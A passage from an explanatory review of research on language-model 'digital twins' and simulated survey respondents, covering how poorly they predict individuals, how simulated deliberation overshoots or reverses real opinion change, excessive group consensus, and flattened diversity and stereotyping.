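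- *Hyper-rationality*: they know too much and reason too well, as with the African countries.

Part of the evidence for the first two is a comparison of how far apart the answers were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of full-record twins differed on average by 0.132 from those of demographic twins, by 0.175 from those of twins with no personal information, and by 0.252 from those of the real people. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the twins. People's answers contain random error that no twin could match, and in Twin-2K-500 people's answers differed from their own earlier ones by about 0.18. Two versions of the same model also share most of their response patterns. Some of the extra distance from people would therefore remain even if the twins were excellent. The low correlations are better evidence that the twins don't capture individuals well.

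### How much of a person the twins miss

A low correlation could mean that the twins miss something real about people, or that people's answers are mostly noise. Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to find out which. Their estimate, which gave the ceiling described earlier, was that 61.2 percent of the variation around the item means is stable. They then split each person's answer further:

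answer = item mean + general tendency + question-specific part + noise

A person's general tendency is how much higher or lower they answer than other people, on average across questions. The question-specific part is the stable difference that remains on a particular question after subtracting that tendency. Suppose the average customer rates the assistant's advice 3.5. The woman with the deposit usually rates things half a point higher than others do, but she rates advice about locking up her money one point lower than her general tendency would suggest. Without noise, her rating of that advice would be 3.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 3.

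In the Twin-2K-500 data, the general tendency accounts for 6.4 percent of the variation around the item means, the question-specific part for 54.8 percent and noise for 38.8 percent. So most of the stable differences between people's answers depend on the question. Knowing that the woman is a generous rater helps very little in predicting what she thinks of fixed deposits.

To measure how much of the question-specific part a set of predictions captures, Ahn and colleagues calculate

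recovery = cov² / (prediction variance × total variance)

where cov is the covariance between the human answers and the predictions for that part, the prediction variance is the variance of the same part of the predictions, and the total variance is that of people's answers around the item means. Dividing the result by the size of the stable question-specific part gives the share recovered.

The twins recovered about 10 percent of what they were meant to capture. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the twins had not received, recovered 58 percent, even though those answers were noisy. People were therefore consistent enough to allow much better predictions than the twins made. The twins did better on the general tendency, recovering about a third of it, but it accounts for only a small part of the differences between people's answers.

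Ahn and colleagues also compared simulated answers with the item mean in four datasets: Twin-2K-500, the 19 studies, political survey questions that researchers had put to the early model GPT-3, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The last column shows de-meaned R², which is higher when the predictions more closely follow people's differences from the average.

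| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Model's de-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 new studies | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| Political survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The item mean predicted people's answers better than the digital twins in every comparison. This undermines the claim that the twins stand in for particular people, though they could still be useful for estimating an average in advance.

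Giving the model information about the person helped, but accuracy was very low without it. In the 19 studies, de-meaned R² was 0.10 percent with no personal information, 2.19 percent with demographics and 4.44 percent with the full record. Neither asking the model to reason first nor switching to GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro beat the full-record score.

#### What training adds

Fine-tuning reduced the twins' under-dispersion, but the differences among the twins then matched those among the real people less well. Peng and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier survey answers. In the 19 studies, this raised the typical spread of the twins' answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread but lowered the question-specific recovery from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the total variation. A developer who looked only at the spread could easily miss this decline.

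In Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues lightly fine-tuned the models on 500 participants, which reduced recovery from 5.67 points to 0.52. Fine-tuning also made the models' averages for each question less accurate in both datasets.

Fine-tuning can appear to work when a model is tested on the same experiments it was trained on. A model fine-tuned on 170 of the SocSci210 experiments had a de-meaned R² of 7.57 percent on those experiments, but 0.73 percent on the 40 that its developers had held back. An untuned GPT-4o-mini scored 1.77 percent on the same 40. Most of what the fine-tuned model learned about differences between people apparently didn't carry over to new questions.

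Park and colleagues had more success. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, which anyone can download, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same GSS questions it would predict. This raised accuracy on new participants from 69.0 to 75.2 percent. A version fine-tuned with demographics instead of interviews and surveys reached only 62.2 percent. Training on answers to the same questions doesn't guarantee success, since the less successful fine-tuning in Twin-2K-500 also used such answers. To predict reflected answers with Park and colleagues' method, researchers would first need to collect follow-up answers to the same question from many other people.

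Ahn and colleagues also compared the twins with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that handles many predictors by keeping their weights small. For each question, they fitted it to some participants' survey records and answers, then used it to predict other participants' answers from their records. Its de-meaned R² was 9.00 percent in the 19 studies and 15.35 percent in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the twins' scores.

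The regression had an advantage over the language model because it was given other people's answers to the question it was predicting, and the language model was given none. Ahn and colleagues therefore present the regression as a measure of what the records contain when such answers are available, not as a rival method. The regression shows that the records hold usable information that the twins missed. But even the better regression score is only a quarter of the 61.2 percent ceiling, so the records, at least as a regression can use them, leave out most of what is stable about people's answers.

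### Predicting later answers from earlier ones

All these studies questioned people at more or less one time. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households repeatedly. It built twins from answers people gave before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. Each of two tests covered 500 people and used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

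On the panel's regular questions, which covered subjects such as health, work, politics and personality, GPT-5.4 predicted 47.8 percent of answers exactly with no information about the person. This rose to 50.7 percent with demographic and household facts, 52.1 percent with a written profile of the person's earlier answers, and 53.1 percent with the profile plus the most relevant original answers. Years of survey history therefore added only about two and a half points over background facts for GPT-5.4. The best result in any setting was 53.6 percent, with Gemini.

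The twins came closer to the overall distribution of answers than the model did with no information about anyone. For GPT-5.4, Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, fell from 0.530 to 0.306. This comparison makes the twins look somewhat better than they are, because a model that answers the same question 500 times without such information tends to vary its answers little. The twins also failed to reproduce the groups of similar respondents that the researchers found in the real answers. In most settings, the simulated and real groupings agreed no better than chance.

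Jia and colleagues found no large differences in the twins' accuracy by gender, age or type of household. Accuracy varied more clearly with how typical the answers were. Twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and for people whose answers follow a common pattern. They did worst for people with rare patterns, for whom an individual simulation could add the most beyond what an average shows.

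This study gets closer to predicting reflection because the twins couldn't see people's later answers, but it doesn't test whether a model can predict a change of mind. For the regular questions, the twins' record of each person came from the panel's one-off surveys, so it didn't include the person's previous answers to those questions. The study also has no retest benchmark, so some of the wrong predictions could reflect noise or real changes in people's lives. It doesn't compare the twins' predictions with simply guessing the most common human answer.

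### Why some results are so much better

Park and colleagues' combined twins outperformed the most common answer by 13.5 points, while the twins that Ahn and colleagues examined did worse than the item mean. The studies used different models and scores, but the questions probably explain much of the difference. GSS questions cover politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions, and a two-hour life story or a set of other GSS answers is very useful for predicting a person's views on these. The same twins did no better than the average in the economic games, where this information is much less useful for predicting what people will do.

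Twin-2K-500 shows a similar divide. The twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variation between people on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 other questions. The stable question-specific part of the variation was about the same size in both sets (55.7 and 49.7 percent), so people were not much more predictable on policy in principle. The twins recovered about a quarter of that part on the policy questions and about a hundredth on the rest. Ahn and colleagues point out that these results can't show whether the records lacked relevant information on the other questions or the model failed to use it.

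Twins do not predict all political answers well. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others. Their political outcomes included less familiar questions, such as what people thought of donors who give to both parties, and knowing someone's party may not help much with those. Twins can also rank people well by how much they support a policy but get the overall level of support wrong. In Twin-2K-500, about 45 percent of people supported increasing deportations of people in the United States illegally, but only 26 percent of twins did.

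The 19 studies can also be read more favourably, as evidence that the twins capture some relative differences between people without needing any answers to the new question. An earlier version of the paper by Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method, which would have needed answers from about 180 participants in the new study to match the twins' correlation. This makes the twins useful to a researcher who wants a rough idea of who is likely to agree with something before running a survey, but less useful to a developer who needs to know what one particular customer thinks.

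Park and colleagues also show that richer records can correct some of the five distortions, at least on GSS questions. Their demographic twins agreed with a simulation that had no personal information 75 percent of the time, but with the real person only 61 percent. The combined twins agreed more often with the person (73 percent) than with that simulation (64 percent). They also agreed with the person slightly more often than with a demographic stereotype, and the gap in accuracy between political groups shrank from 7.9 points to 5.2, the same as the gap in people's own consistency. Richer records didn't reduce hyper-rationality in the games.

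The results so far give little sign that a better model is enough, though newer models may do better. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not beat GPT-4.1 in the 19 studies. Given the same information, the three models in the Dutch study differed by at most about three points in exact matches on the panel's regular questions. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of Park and colleagues' interview twins from 85 to 87 percent of people's own consistency, though the two versions of the paper may not have scored exactly the same questions. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised it to 92 percent. A developer with a fixed budget would probably gain more from asking customers about fees, savings and past advice than from paying for a stronger model.

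## How simulated opinion change compares with real opinion change

A model that predicts individuals' answers poorly could still predict well how a briefing or discussion shifts opinion on average. Four studies from 2026 checked this against real people. Two imitated deliberative polls, and two replayed recorded group discussions. Most of the simulations got the shift wrong, often moving too far and sometimes in the wrong direction.

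### Views of the other party

The personas in *Before You Poll with LLMs* are based on participants in America in One Room, the 2019 deliberative poll. Each persona lists 13 facts about one participant, such as party, age, income and state, but none of the participant's opinions. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions as all 526 personas, before and after reading the briefing. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 questions as all 526, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 answered 20 questions as 100 of them. Every model had to reply with only a number, without reasoning.

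For the main results, participants rated five statements about "those people", meaning the other party, from 0 to 10. Higher scores mean more hostility. Real participants' scores changed by −0.21 on average. Scores for GPT-5.1's personas changed by +0.50, in the opposite direction, which the paper calls a reversal. Gemini (−1.36), Claude (−1.04) and Llama (−1.42) overshot, moving in the right direction but too far. DeepSeek's average change was +0.02, and 97 percent of its answers changed by less than a point, compared with about a quarter of people's. The paper calls this rigidity.

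These averages exaggerate the overshoot because they include the one friendly statement scored in the wrong direction. After correction, people moved by −0.62, Gemini by −1.31 and GPT-5.1 by +0.53. Gemini moved about twice as far as people, rather than six and a half times as far, while GPT-5.1 still moved in the opposite direction from people. The paper doesn't give Claude's and Llama's answers to each statement, so correcting their averages would require the underlying data.

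The average answers before and after the briefing show that the models went wrong in different places.

| Statement about "those people" | Real participants | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know enough | 5.97 → 5.96 | 4.75 → 6.03 | 6.22 → 5.03 |
| Believe things that aren't true | 7.67 → 7.37 | 4.47 → 4.93 | 5.73 → 3.37 |
| Are not thinking clearly | 6.03 → 4.61 | 5.54 → 5.71 | 6.87 → 3.63 |
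| Look out for their own interests | 7.52 → 7.17 | 7.16 → 7.83 | 7.69 → 7.82 |
| Have good reasons for their views | 5.02 → 6.02 | 7.59 → 7.51 | 5.54 → 5.43 |

On the four critical statements, people's average fell from 6.80 to 6.28. GPT-5.1's average rose from 5.48 to 6.13, starting much too low but ending quite close to people's. Gemini's fell from 6.63 to 4.96, starting close to people's but ending far too low. A pollster who checked only the follow-up answers to these statements would prefer GPT-5.1, even though it moved in the wrong direction and Gemini moved in the right one. Subtracting the first answer from the second removes a model's error only if the error is the same both times. The paper relies on this subtraction to argue that a wrong starting point doesn't matter, but on the first statement GPT-5.1 was 1.2 points too low before the briefing and almost exactly right after it.

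GPT-5.1 moved the opposite way from people on 12 of 47 policy questions, but on four of the five questions about the other party. The paper concludes that the model fails mainly where party identity is at stake. The evidence for this is weak because there were only five such questions, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The comparison is also not quite fair to the models, because the participants talked in moderated small groups and questioned experts as well as reading the briefing. Meeting supporters of the other party in person is an obvious reason to become less hostile towards them, and reading about taxes and immigration doesn't provide that experience. People who had only read the briefing might not have softened at all, so we can't be sure that GPT-5.1 was wrong about the effect of reading. This difference also makes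 the overshoot more striking, because Gemini's personas softened more after reading a text than people did after the whole event, and Claude's and Llama's probably did too.

### Whether the briefing caused the change

To test the briefing's effect, the researchers replaced it with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess. Both GPT-5.1 and Gemini then moved by −0.75. This and the other averages in this part use the paper's original scoring, on which people moved by −0.21. GPT-5.1 became friendlier to the other party after reading these articles, but more hostile after reading balanced arguments about policy. The researchers infer that political content triggers the reversal, which seems right.

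The test casts just as much doubt on Gemini's results, because over half of its apparent response to the briefing also appeared when it was given an irrelevant text. Random variation should mostly cancel out across 526 personas, so putting any long text before the question seems to lower the answers.

Another test changed only the wording, replacing "those people" with the name of the opposing party, so that a Republican persona had to say whether Democrats "just don't know enough". Gemini's average shift among Democratic and Republican personas shrank from about −1.5 to −0.34, while real Democrats and Republicans had moved by about −0.2. The participants understood from the survey whom "those people" meant, but the phrase may be ambiguous to a model that receives each question separately. Much of Gemini's overshoot might therefore come from an unclear question. "Those people" is even harder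 to interpret for the 200 personas who were political independents, who have no obvious opposing party.

The paper's explanation for these failures is "self-sycophancy". Sycophancy usually means telling users what they want to hear, but here the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of working out how the information would affect that person. GPT-5.1's results fit this description. When the questions named a party, its personas became more critical of the other party (+0.24) and much less critical of their own (−1.09), as one might expect of a stereotypical partisan.

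Gemini's results fit less well. The paper says Gemini follows a stereotype of people who favour their own side, because its score for questions about the persona's own party rose by 0.42. But four of the five statements are criticisms, so a higher score should mean the personas became more critical of their own party. The poll also didn't ask real participants these questions about their own party, so neither model's change can be compared with a human one. The paper acknowledges that behaviour alone can't show whether a model is retrieving a stereotype or has learned another association that produces the same answers.

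They also tried several remedies, but none fixed both the direction and the size of the change. Adding simulated comments from other participants reduced GPT-5.1's shift from +0.50 to +0.17, but increased Gemini's to 18 times the human figure, or nearly four points on the ten-point scale. Leaving the party out of the persona cut Gemini's shift by about a third. A prompt that improves one model can therefore make another much worse, and a developer would need real follow-up answers to find this out.

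### A poll on two nuclear reactors

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) imitated more of the event. In 2017, a South Korean deliberative poll asked 471 citizens whether the country should resume or halt construction of the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 nuclear reactors. The organisers released individual records from the first survey. For each of six models, Jang and colleagues used 498 of these records to build simulated citizens (agents) that matched the panel's mix of initial opinions, ages and sexes.

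The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's arguments and answered again. They then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six and answered after each round. The table shows the percentage who chose to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | First survey | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
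| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

A majority of the real panel favoured resuming construction, but in every model a majority of the agents ended up in favour of halting it. The information raised support slightly among people but lowered it in five of the six models. Two models looked accurate after reading the summaries only because errors cancelled out. Qwen's final figure of 61.4 percent, for instance, was close to the panel's 59.3, but it had fallen 28 points from a starting figure that was much too high.

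A baseline that assumed no change in opinion would have missed the panel's final figure by 2.2 points, while the closest model after discussion, GPT-4.1-mini, missed it by 10.1 points.

However, the panel's opinions changed more than the table shows, because the table leaves out undecided people. Their share of the panel fell from 35.8 to 3.3 percent. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting rose from about 28 to 39 percent.

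Some models reproduced this when they could reserve judgment. The undecided share fell from 37 to 9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and from 31 to 7 percent for Qwen. Others started far from the panel's undecided share, at 11 percent for GPT-6-sol and 67 percent for GPT-6-luna. Even after the discussion, 13 to 29 percent of a model's agents would have had to change their answers to match the panel's final split.

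#### Whether the models knew the result

All six models could correctly identify which side the real panel had recommended. Their simulations might therefore have copied the real outcome, so Jang and colleagues repeated them with a fictional plant called Garam and removed the date and some place names. No model's result moved more than two points closer to the real final result, and three moved further away. In GPT-6-luna's simulation, final support for resuming construction fell from 45.0 percent in the original version to 18.7 percent in the fictional one.

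Knowledge of the outcome therefore can't explain why the simulations failed, and it may have made them look better than they were. In the first survey, simulated support from five models was also 4 to 26 points lower for the fictional plant. The real name may have led the models to draw on the known result or on other facts about South Korea in 2017. Either way, a researcher who tests a simulation on a famous poll could overestimate how well it will do on an unknown one.

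#### What the agents lacked

Jang and colleagues gave each agent only an age, sex, province, occupation and party. With these facts, the models correctly identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons where two groups differed by more than five points in the first survey. But it is hard to tell from these facts whether someone fears an accident more than an electricity bill, which seems important for predicting how that person would react to the arguments. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, though it might have helped the models use the information.

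The simulated event also included much less than the real one. The real panel had study materials, expert presentations and a three-day session with moderators and questions. The agents had only two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, written by the researchers. Different summaries might have changed the agents' opinions differently. The study shows that this simplified substitute for the poll gave the wrong answer, but not which missing part caused the error.

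When the prompt told agents which side their real respondent had first chosen, the final results came closer to the panel's, at 43 to 54 percent, mostly because the agents copied that choice. For 30 to 49 percent of these agents, the respondent's first choice differed from the agent's own answer after reading the summaries. Of those agents, 88 to 100 percent ended on the side the prompt had given them.

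### Whether the discussion caused the change

Jang and colleagues reran the nuclear poll, replacing the discussion with monologues that the other agents couldn't see. The agents' opinions moved almost as far as they had with discussion. Final support for resuming construction differed between the two versions by three points or less in four models, by about six in Qwen and by about nine in Claude Haiku.

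The same thing happened in separate experiments on Korean environmental and family policy. Each group started with three agents on each side of a question. By the end, between 35 and 50 percent of agents had changed position, and the even split had become a clear majority on six of the seven questions that the researchers could test this way. In five of the six models, agents ended in nearly the same place when they wrote monologues without seeing one another's responses, even though the group transcripts looked like real deliberation, with agents responding to one another more in each round. With GPT-6-sol, groups also finished close together on most questions, whether they began unanimously for one side, unanimously for the other or evenly split.

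Peers had some effect. In GPT-6-sol's groups, the final count differed more between a discussion and a monologue than between two runs of the same monologue, by 0.32 of an agent. Repeating the survey without any speaking changed 16 percent of GPT-6-sol's answers (5 to 30 percent across the models) but left the groups near an even split. So the groups moved mainly because the agents spoke. Each agent's speeches probably drift towards whichever side is more persuasive to the model, and its later answers follow the speeches.

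This kind of control can show that discussion has little effect on simulated participants, but it can't show that people are different, because the real study had no group that spent the three days reflecting alone. The experiments by Tessler and colleagues do suggest that exchange matters to people, since agreement rose only in the groups that held a discussion.

#### Who appears to be speaking

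The next test gave each agent one argument against its current position and varied only the source given in the prompt. With GPT-6-sol, 18 percent of agents switched sides when the prompt attributed the argument to another participant, 34 percent when it attributed the argument to an expert, 75 percent when it gave no source, and 93 percent when it attributed the argument to the agent's own previous turn.

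The other models were similar in two respects. Labelling an argument as another participant's always made it less persuasive than leaving out the source, and between 81 and 93 percent of agents switched when the argument was labelled as their own. A person told that she had just argued for the opposite side would be baffled and might say there had been a mistake. A model has no memory apart from its prompt, so it may treat the label as new evidence about which view the persona holds.

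People might also trust an expert more than a stranger, and the study has no human results for this test. Still, the difference in effect between a participant's argument and the same words without a source is a problem for simulating discussions, because participants are meant to influence one another.

The influence of an agent's own words also explains why reminding it of its starting position has such a large effect. In the policy experiments, 40 to 50 percent of agents changed sides if the prompt didn't mention their starting position. Adding one line that stated the position reduced this to between 0 and 27 percent, depending on the model and on how the researchers had assigned the position. A developer could change how easily simulated customers change their minds by adding or removing one sentence, and she couldn't use either version to learn how easily her real customers change theirs.

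### Groups that agree too much

A group's average opinion can stay the same while its members' opinions move closer together or further apart. Shao (2026) measured this in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* by simulating 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards and decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". If the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, the right answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4.

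Shao created an agent for each participant, gave it that person's answer from before the discussion and told it to defend that answer. The agents then discussed the puzzle and gave final answers. One set of simulations used deepseek-v4-flash in its ordinary chat mode, and the other used the same model in its reasoning mode.

It was hard to establish how often the real groups had agreed, because about a fifth of the participants never posted a message and the dataset keeps their old answers on record. If those count as final answers, only 24 percent of groups reached full consensus. The figure is 52 percent if only submitted answers are counted, and 57 percent if only people who posted are counted. The agents, by contrast, were silent only 0.2 percent of the time.

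The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which every person spoke. Full consensus was reached in 51.1 percent of these groups, compared with 85.2 percent of the matching simulated groups in chat mode and 95.6 percent in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, which can bias a finding, but it produced smaller gaps (34 and 44 points) than the comparison planned in advance (62 and 72 points), partly because the planned one counted silent people as disagreeing. Using the answers people had submitted in 98 groups gave almost the same gaps as the fairest comparison. The 45 groups had only 3.2 members on average, so larger groups might behave differently.

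The simulated groups usually reached consensus whether or not their answer was right. Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle, which kept the logic but made the puzzle harder to recognize. In reasoning mode, 98.7 percent of groups still reached full consensus, but the share that agreed on a correct answer fell from 84.0 to 24.7 percent, and the share that agreed on a wrong one rose from 12.0 to 74.0 percent. Somebody using these groups to forecast a committee's decision might mistake their unanimity for a sign that the answer was obvious.

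#### Where the studies disagree about peers

Shao also hid the other members' messages. In chat mode, full consensus fell from 87 to 31 percent, a very different result from that of the sealed monologues, so most of the agreement depended on the agents seeing one another's messages. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100 to 91 percent, because nearly all the agents solved the familiar puzzle by themselves.

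The number of possible answers may explain part of the difference. Jang and colleagues gave agents two options, so a group could become unanimous if each agent separately drifted towards the side the model preferred. The four-card task allows sixteen selections, so agents that start with different wrong answers are unlikely to settle on the same one by chance, and need to see each other's messages to coordinate. Another possible reason is that Shao measured agreement within each group, while the nuclear poll's main result is an average across all groups, which can stay the same even if discussion changes who agrees with whom.

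The two studies also got different results from reminders. In Shao's chat mode, telling agents to defend their assigned answer reduced full consensus across all 100 groups from 98.7 to 81.7 percent, but repeating that answer at the start of every turn raised consensus slightly, to 86.0 percent. In the policy discussions, one line kept most agents where they had started. A model may be more likely to keep defending an assigned policy than a card selection it can identify as wrong. In reasoning mode, only 17 percent of agents kept their original answer throughout. Individual accuracy rose from 11 to 85 percent during the discussion, compared with 11 to 33 percent among people, which suggests that the model was using knowledge the participants didn't have.

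#### Discussions without a right answer

In a much smaller study, Shao found that simulated discussion produced too little agreement. Twenty participants in a Japanese classroom split into five groups to discuss the ethics of using AI in hiring. Eight had looked for a job before and twelve had not. The distance between the average opinions of these two sets of people, across five questions, fell from 2.59 before they read about the issue to 0.60 after they discussed it. In two versions of the simulation, the gap closed about a third as much as it did among the real participants. In a third version, which repeated each agent's initial opinions at every turn, it closed 64 percent as much.

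Shao suggests that agents may agree too readily when a question has a right answer and too rarely when it doesn't, but twenty people and a single run of each version are too little evidence to establish that. The two studies also measured different things, since a gap between average opinions can close without any group becoming unanimous. The simulated groups often became unanimous on the Korean policy questions even though those had no right answer, but there were no human discussions of those questions to compare them with.

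A much larger dataset confirms the tendency to agree too much. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) assigned 2,832 Americans to 708 groups of four and gave each group one of 107 statements to discuss. Participants privately rated their agreement with the statement and gave a reason. They then wrote a short post and chatted with one other member, repeated this with the other two, and privately rated their agreement again. Each language-model agent simulated one participant and was given that person's demographic details, first rating, reason and first post.

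To measure convergence, Chuang and colleagues calculated the change in the spread of opinion within each group:

change in spread = standard deviation of final opinions − standard deviation of initial opinions

A negative number means that the members moved closer together. The average was close to zero for people and clearly negative for the agents, in both private ratings and public posts. These averages cover the seven statements that researchers had linked to a factual or scientific answer, such as one about whether the position of the planets at birth can influence personality. The agents may have moved closer together partly because the model already tended toward one side, so the result is compatible with Shao's suggestion. The other 100 statements, on subjects such as euthanasia and tariffs, would be a better test of that suggestion.

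The private ratings are useful because people may agree in public without changing their minds. But the human groups may not be typical of ordinary conversation, because Chuang and colleagues kept only groups in which all four people finished and wrote about the topic in every phase. This excludes silent members, who strongly affected Shao's figures.

### Training on real conversations

The *DEBATE* data can also show whether errors build up during a simulated discussion. In one setting, the model saw the real conversation so far and wrote only the next message. In the other, the models wrote nearly everything after the first post. Another language model scored the opinion in each message from −2.5 to +2.5, and Chuang and colleagues compared the agent's scores with the person's. Every model's error was larger when it responded to simulated messages than to real ones, with GPT-5-mini's average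 rising from 1.04 points to 1.28. Once an agent misrepresents someone, the others reply to things the real person would not have said.

Chuang and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. Training it to write the messages people had written reduced its average error in full conversations on new topics from 1.68 to 1.47. Another method, which trains the model to prefer the person's message to one of its own, reduced the error to 1.36. With familiar topics but new groups, the first method made no difference in full conversations (1.65 before and after), while the second again reduced the error to 1.36. Both methods brought the amount of convergence much closer to that of human groups, even though the training rewarded only individual messages, not final opinions.

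That is the most hopeful result in the four studies, because it suggests that records of real conversations can reduce language models' excessive agreement. The error is still large, at more than a quarter of the five-point scale, and an ordinary GPT-5-mini had a similar error without any extra training, although the test conversations were not exactly the same. A realistic spread within a group also doesn't show that the simulation is right about any particular member.

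### Predicting who changes their mind

None of the four studies gives detailed digital twins the same evidence as the people they imitate and then scores how well the twins predict each person's change. The twins built from long interviews and survey histories were used to predict people's current answers. The simulations that included briefings and discussions used only short descriptions of people, in some cases with a starting opinion. These results don't show whether more detailed records would have made those simulations more accurate.

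*Before You Poll with LLMs* comes closest to reporting a result for individuals. On the questions about the other party, it reports how often a GPT-5.1 persona moved in the opposite direction from the participant it was based on, leaving out cases in which either didn't move. The average across 415 personas was 52.6 percent. Choosing each persona's direction at random would give about 50 percent, though the paper presents its figure as evidence that the reversal was widespread. On this evidence, the personas' movements were almost no help in predicting which participants would become more hostile and which less.

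The nuclear poll can't provide a better test because its organisers didn't release individual records from the later surveys, but *DEBATE* could. It has private ratings from before and after the discussion for all 2,832 participants, and the agents in the full simulations also gave final ratings. Chuang and colleagues leave the analysis of individuals to later work. Anyone with the data could calculate the correlation between real and simulated change scores, and check whether the agents predict change more accurately than a baseline that assumes no change and one that moves extreme answers towards the middle.

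## Flattened diversity, stereotypes and the model's own opinions

Suppose that nearly all the simulated bank customers give the assistant's advice a rating of two after reading the terms. The model may be giving each customer the most typical answer for someone of her age and job. It may be relying on a stereotype of nurses as cautious with money. Or it may give a two to any advice that hides a penalty, whoever it is simulating. The ratings look the same in all three cases, but each fault needs its own test, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

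### Flattening

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four language models from 2023 with 3,200 people from 16 American demographic groups. The groups included Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. The researchers told the models to speak from the perspective of a member of each group. People and models answered open questions, and each group and each model gave 100 answers per question.

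The models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three points. People placed their own answers on the scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers, which may account for part of the difference. But comparisons of wording and meaning also found less variation among the models' answers. For example, simulated non-binary people often described how difficult it is to have their pronouns ignored. One real participant reported using both he/him and they/them, and another wrote that there are many misconceptions about pronouns and about who counts as non-binary.

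Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text that actually comes next, which they argue discourages a wide range of answers. That explanation seems incomplete. Suppose 70 percent of a group's writing expresses view A and 30 percent expresses view B. A model that gives A a probability of p has an average loss of

loss = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

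The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when p = 0.7. A model that nearly always produced A, with p = 0.99, would have a loss of 1.39. This kind of training should therefore preserve the minority view at the rate it appears in the text.

Some of the narrowing probably comes from later training, in which developers teach a chatbot to prefer certain kinds of answer. Wang and colleagues suspect this training makes the GPT models' answers especially flat. Variety also depends on "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 didn't solve the problem. GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.

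To detect flattening, a developer should calculate the spread ratio within each demographic cell, such as nurses in their forties, as well as for the whole sample, because the overall ratio can look right even when the spread within cells is wrong. Suppose that 10 percent of the variance in real ratings lies between occupations and 90 percent within them, and that the simulation reverses those figures. The total spread would be correct, but simulated nurses would vary far less than real nurses do, and the average ratings of different occupations would be too far apart.

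Agreement within a cell is also easy to calculate. The chance that two members picked at random give the same answer is

agreement = Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of the cell that gives answer k. If 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 percent of real nurses give ratings of one to five, agreement is about 0.23. If 90 percent of simulated nurses say three and the rest say four, it is 0.82.

A simulated person's answers can also be too uniform. *Plausible but Not Valid* compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about work. The standard deviation of one person's answers across the questions was 1.19 for employees and 0.79 for the simulations. A simple classifier could usually tell a model's questionnaires from the human ones almost perfectly. This suggests that developers can test simulated customers the same way and, if a classifier easily picks them out, look at which differences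 it uses.

Numerical ratings may hide some variety. Two women might both give the advice a two, one because she thinks the penalty is unfair and the other because the assistant was careless. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Too Open for Opinion?* for letting simulated people answer in their own words and for generating several divergent answers. They found that only 11 of 53 earlier simulation studies included any free text. Free text can reveal differences between simulated people but won't necessarily create any, since the free-text answers that Wang and colleagues collected still lacked variety.

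Adding real details about individuals helps more directly, because two nurses with different histories then have different personas. If the aim is only to collect a wide range of reactions, the personas need not be demographic. In Wang and colleagues' tests, random five-sentence descriptions of people's pets, meals and hobbies produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models.

### Stereotypes

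Flattening makes the simulated members of a group too similar to each other, whatever they say. Stereotyping makes their answers wrong because the label in the prompt influences them too much.

Wang and colleagues suggest one reason for this. People seldom mention their identity when they write online. A blind woman who posts about immigration probably won't mention that she is blind, so a model can't learn from her post what blind people think about immigration. Much of the text that does mention blindness comes from sighted people. A model asked to answer as a blind person may therefore answer the way sighted people imagine a blind person would. When GPT-4 answered as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that not being able to see images of crowds at the border affected the person's view of immigration.

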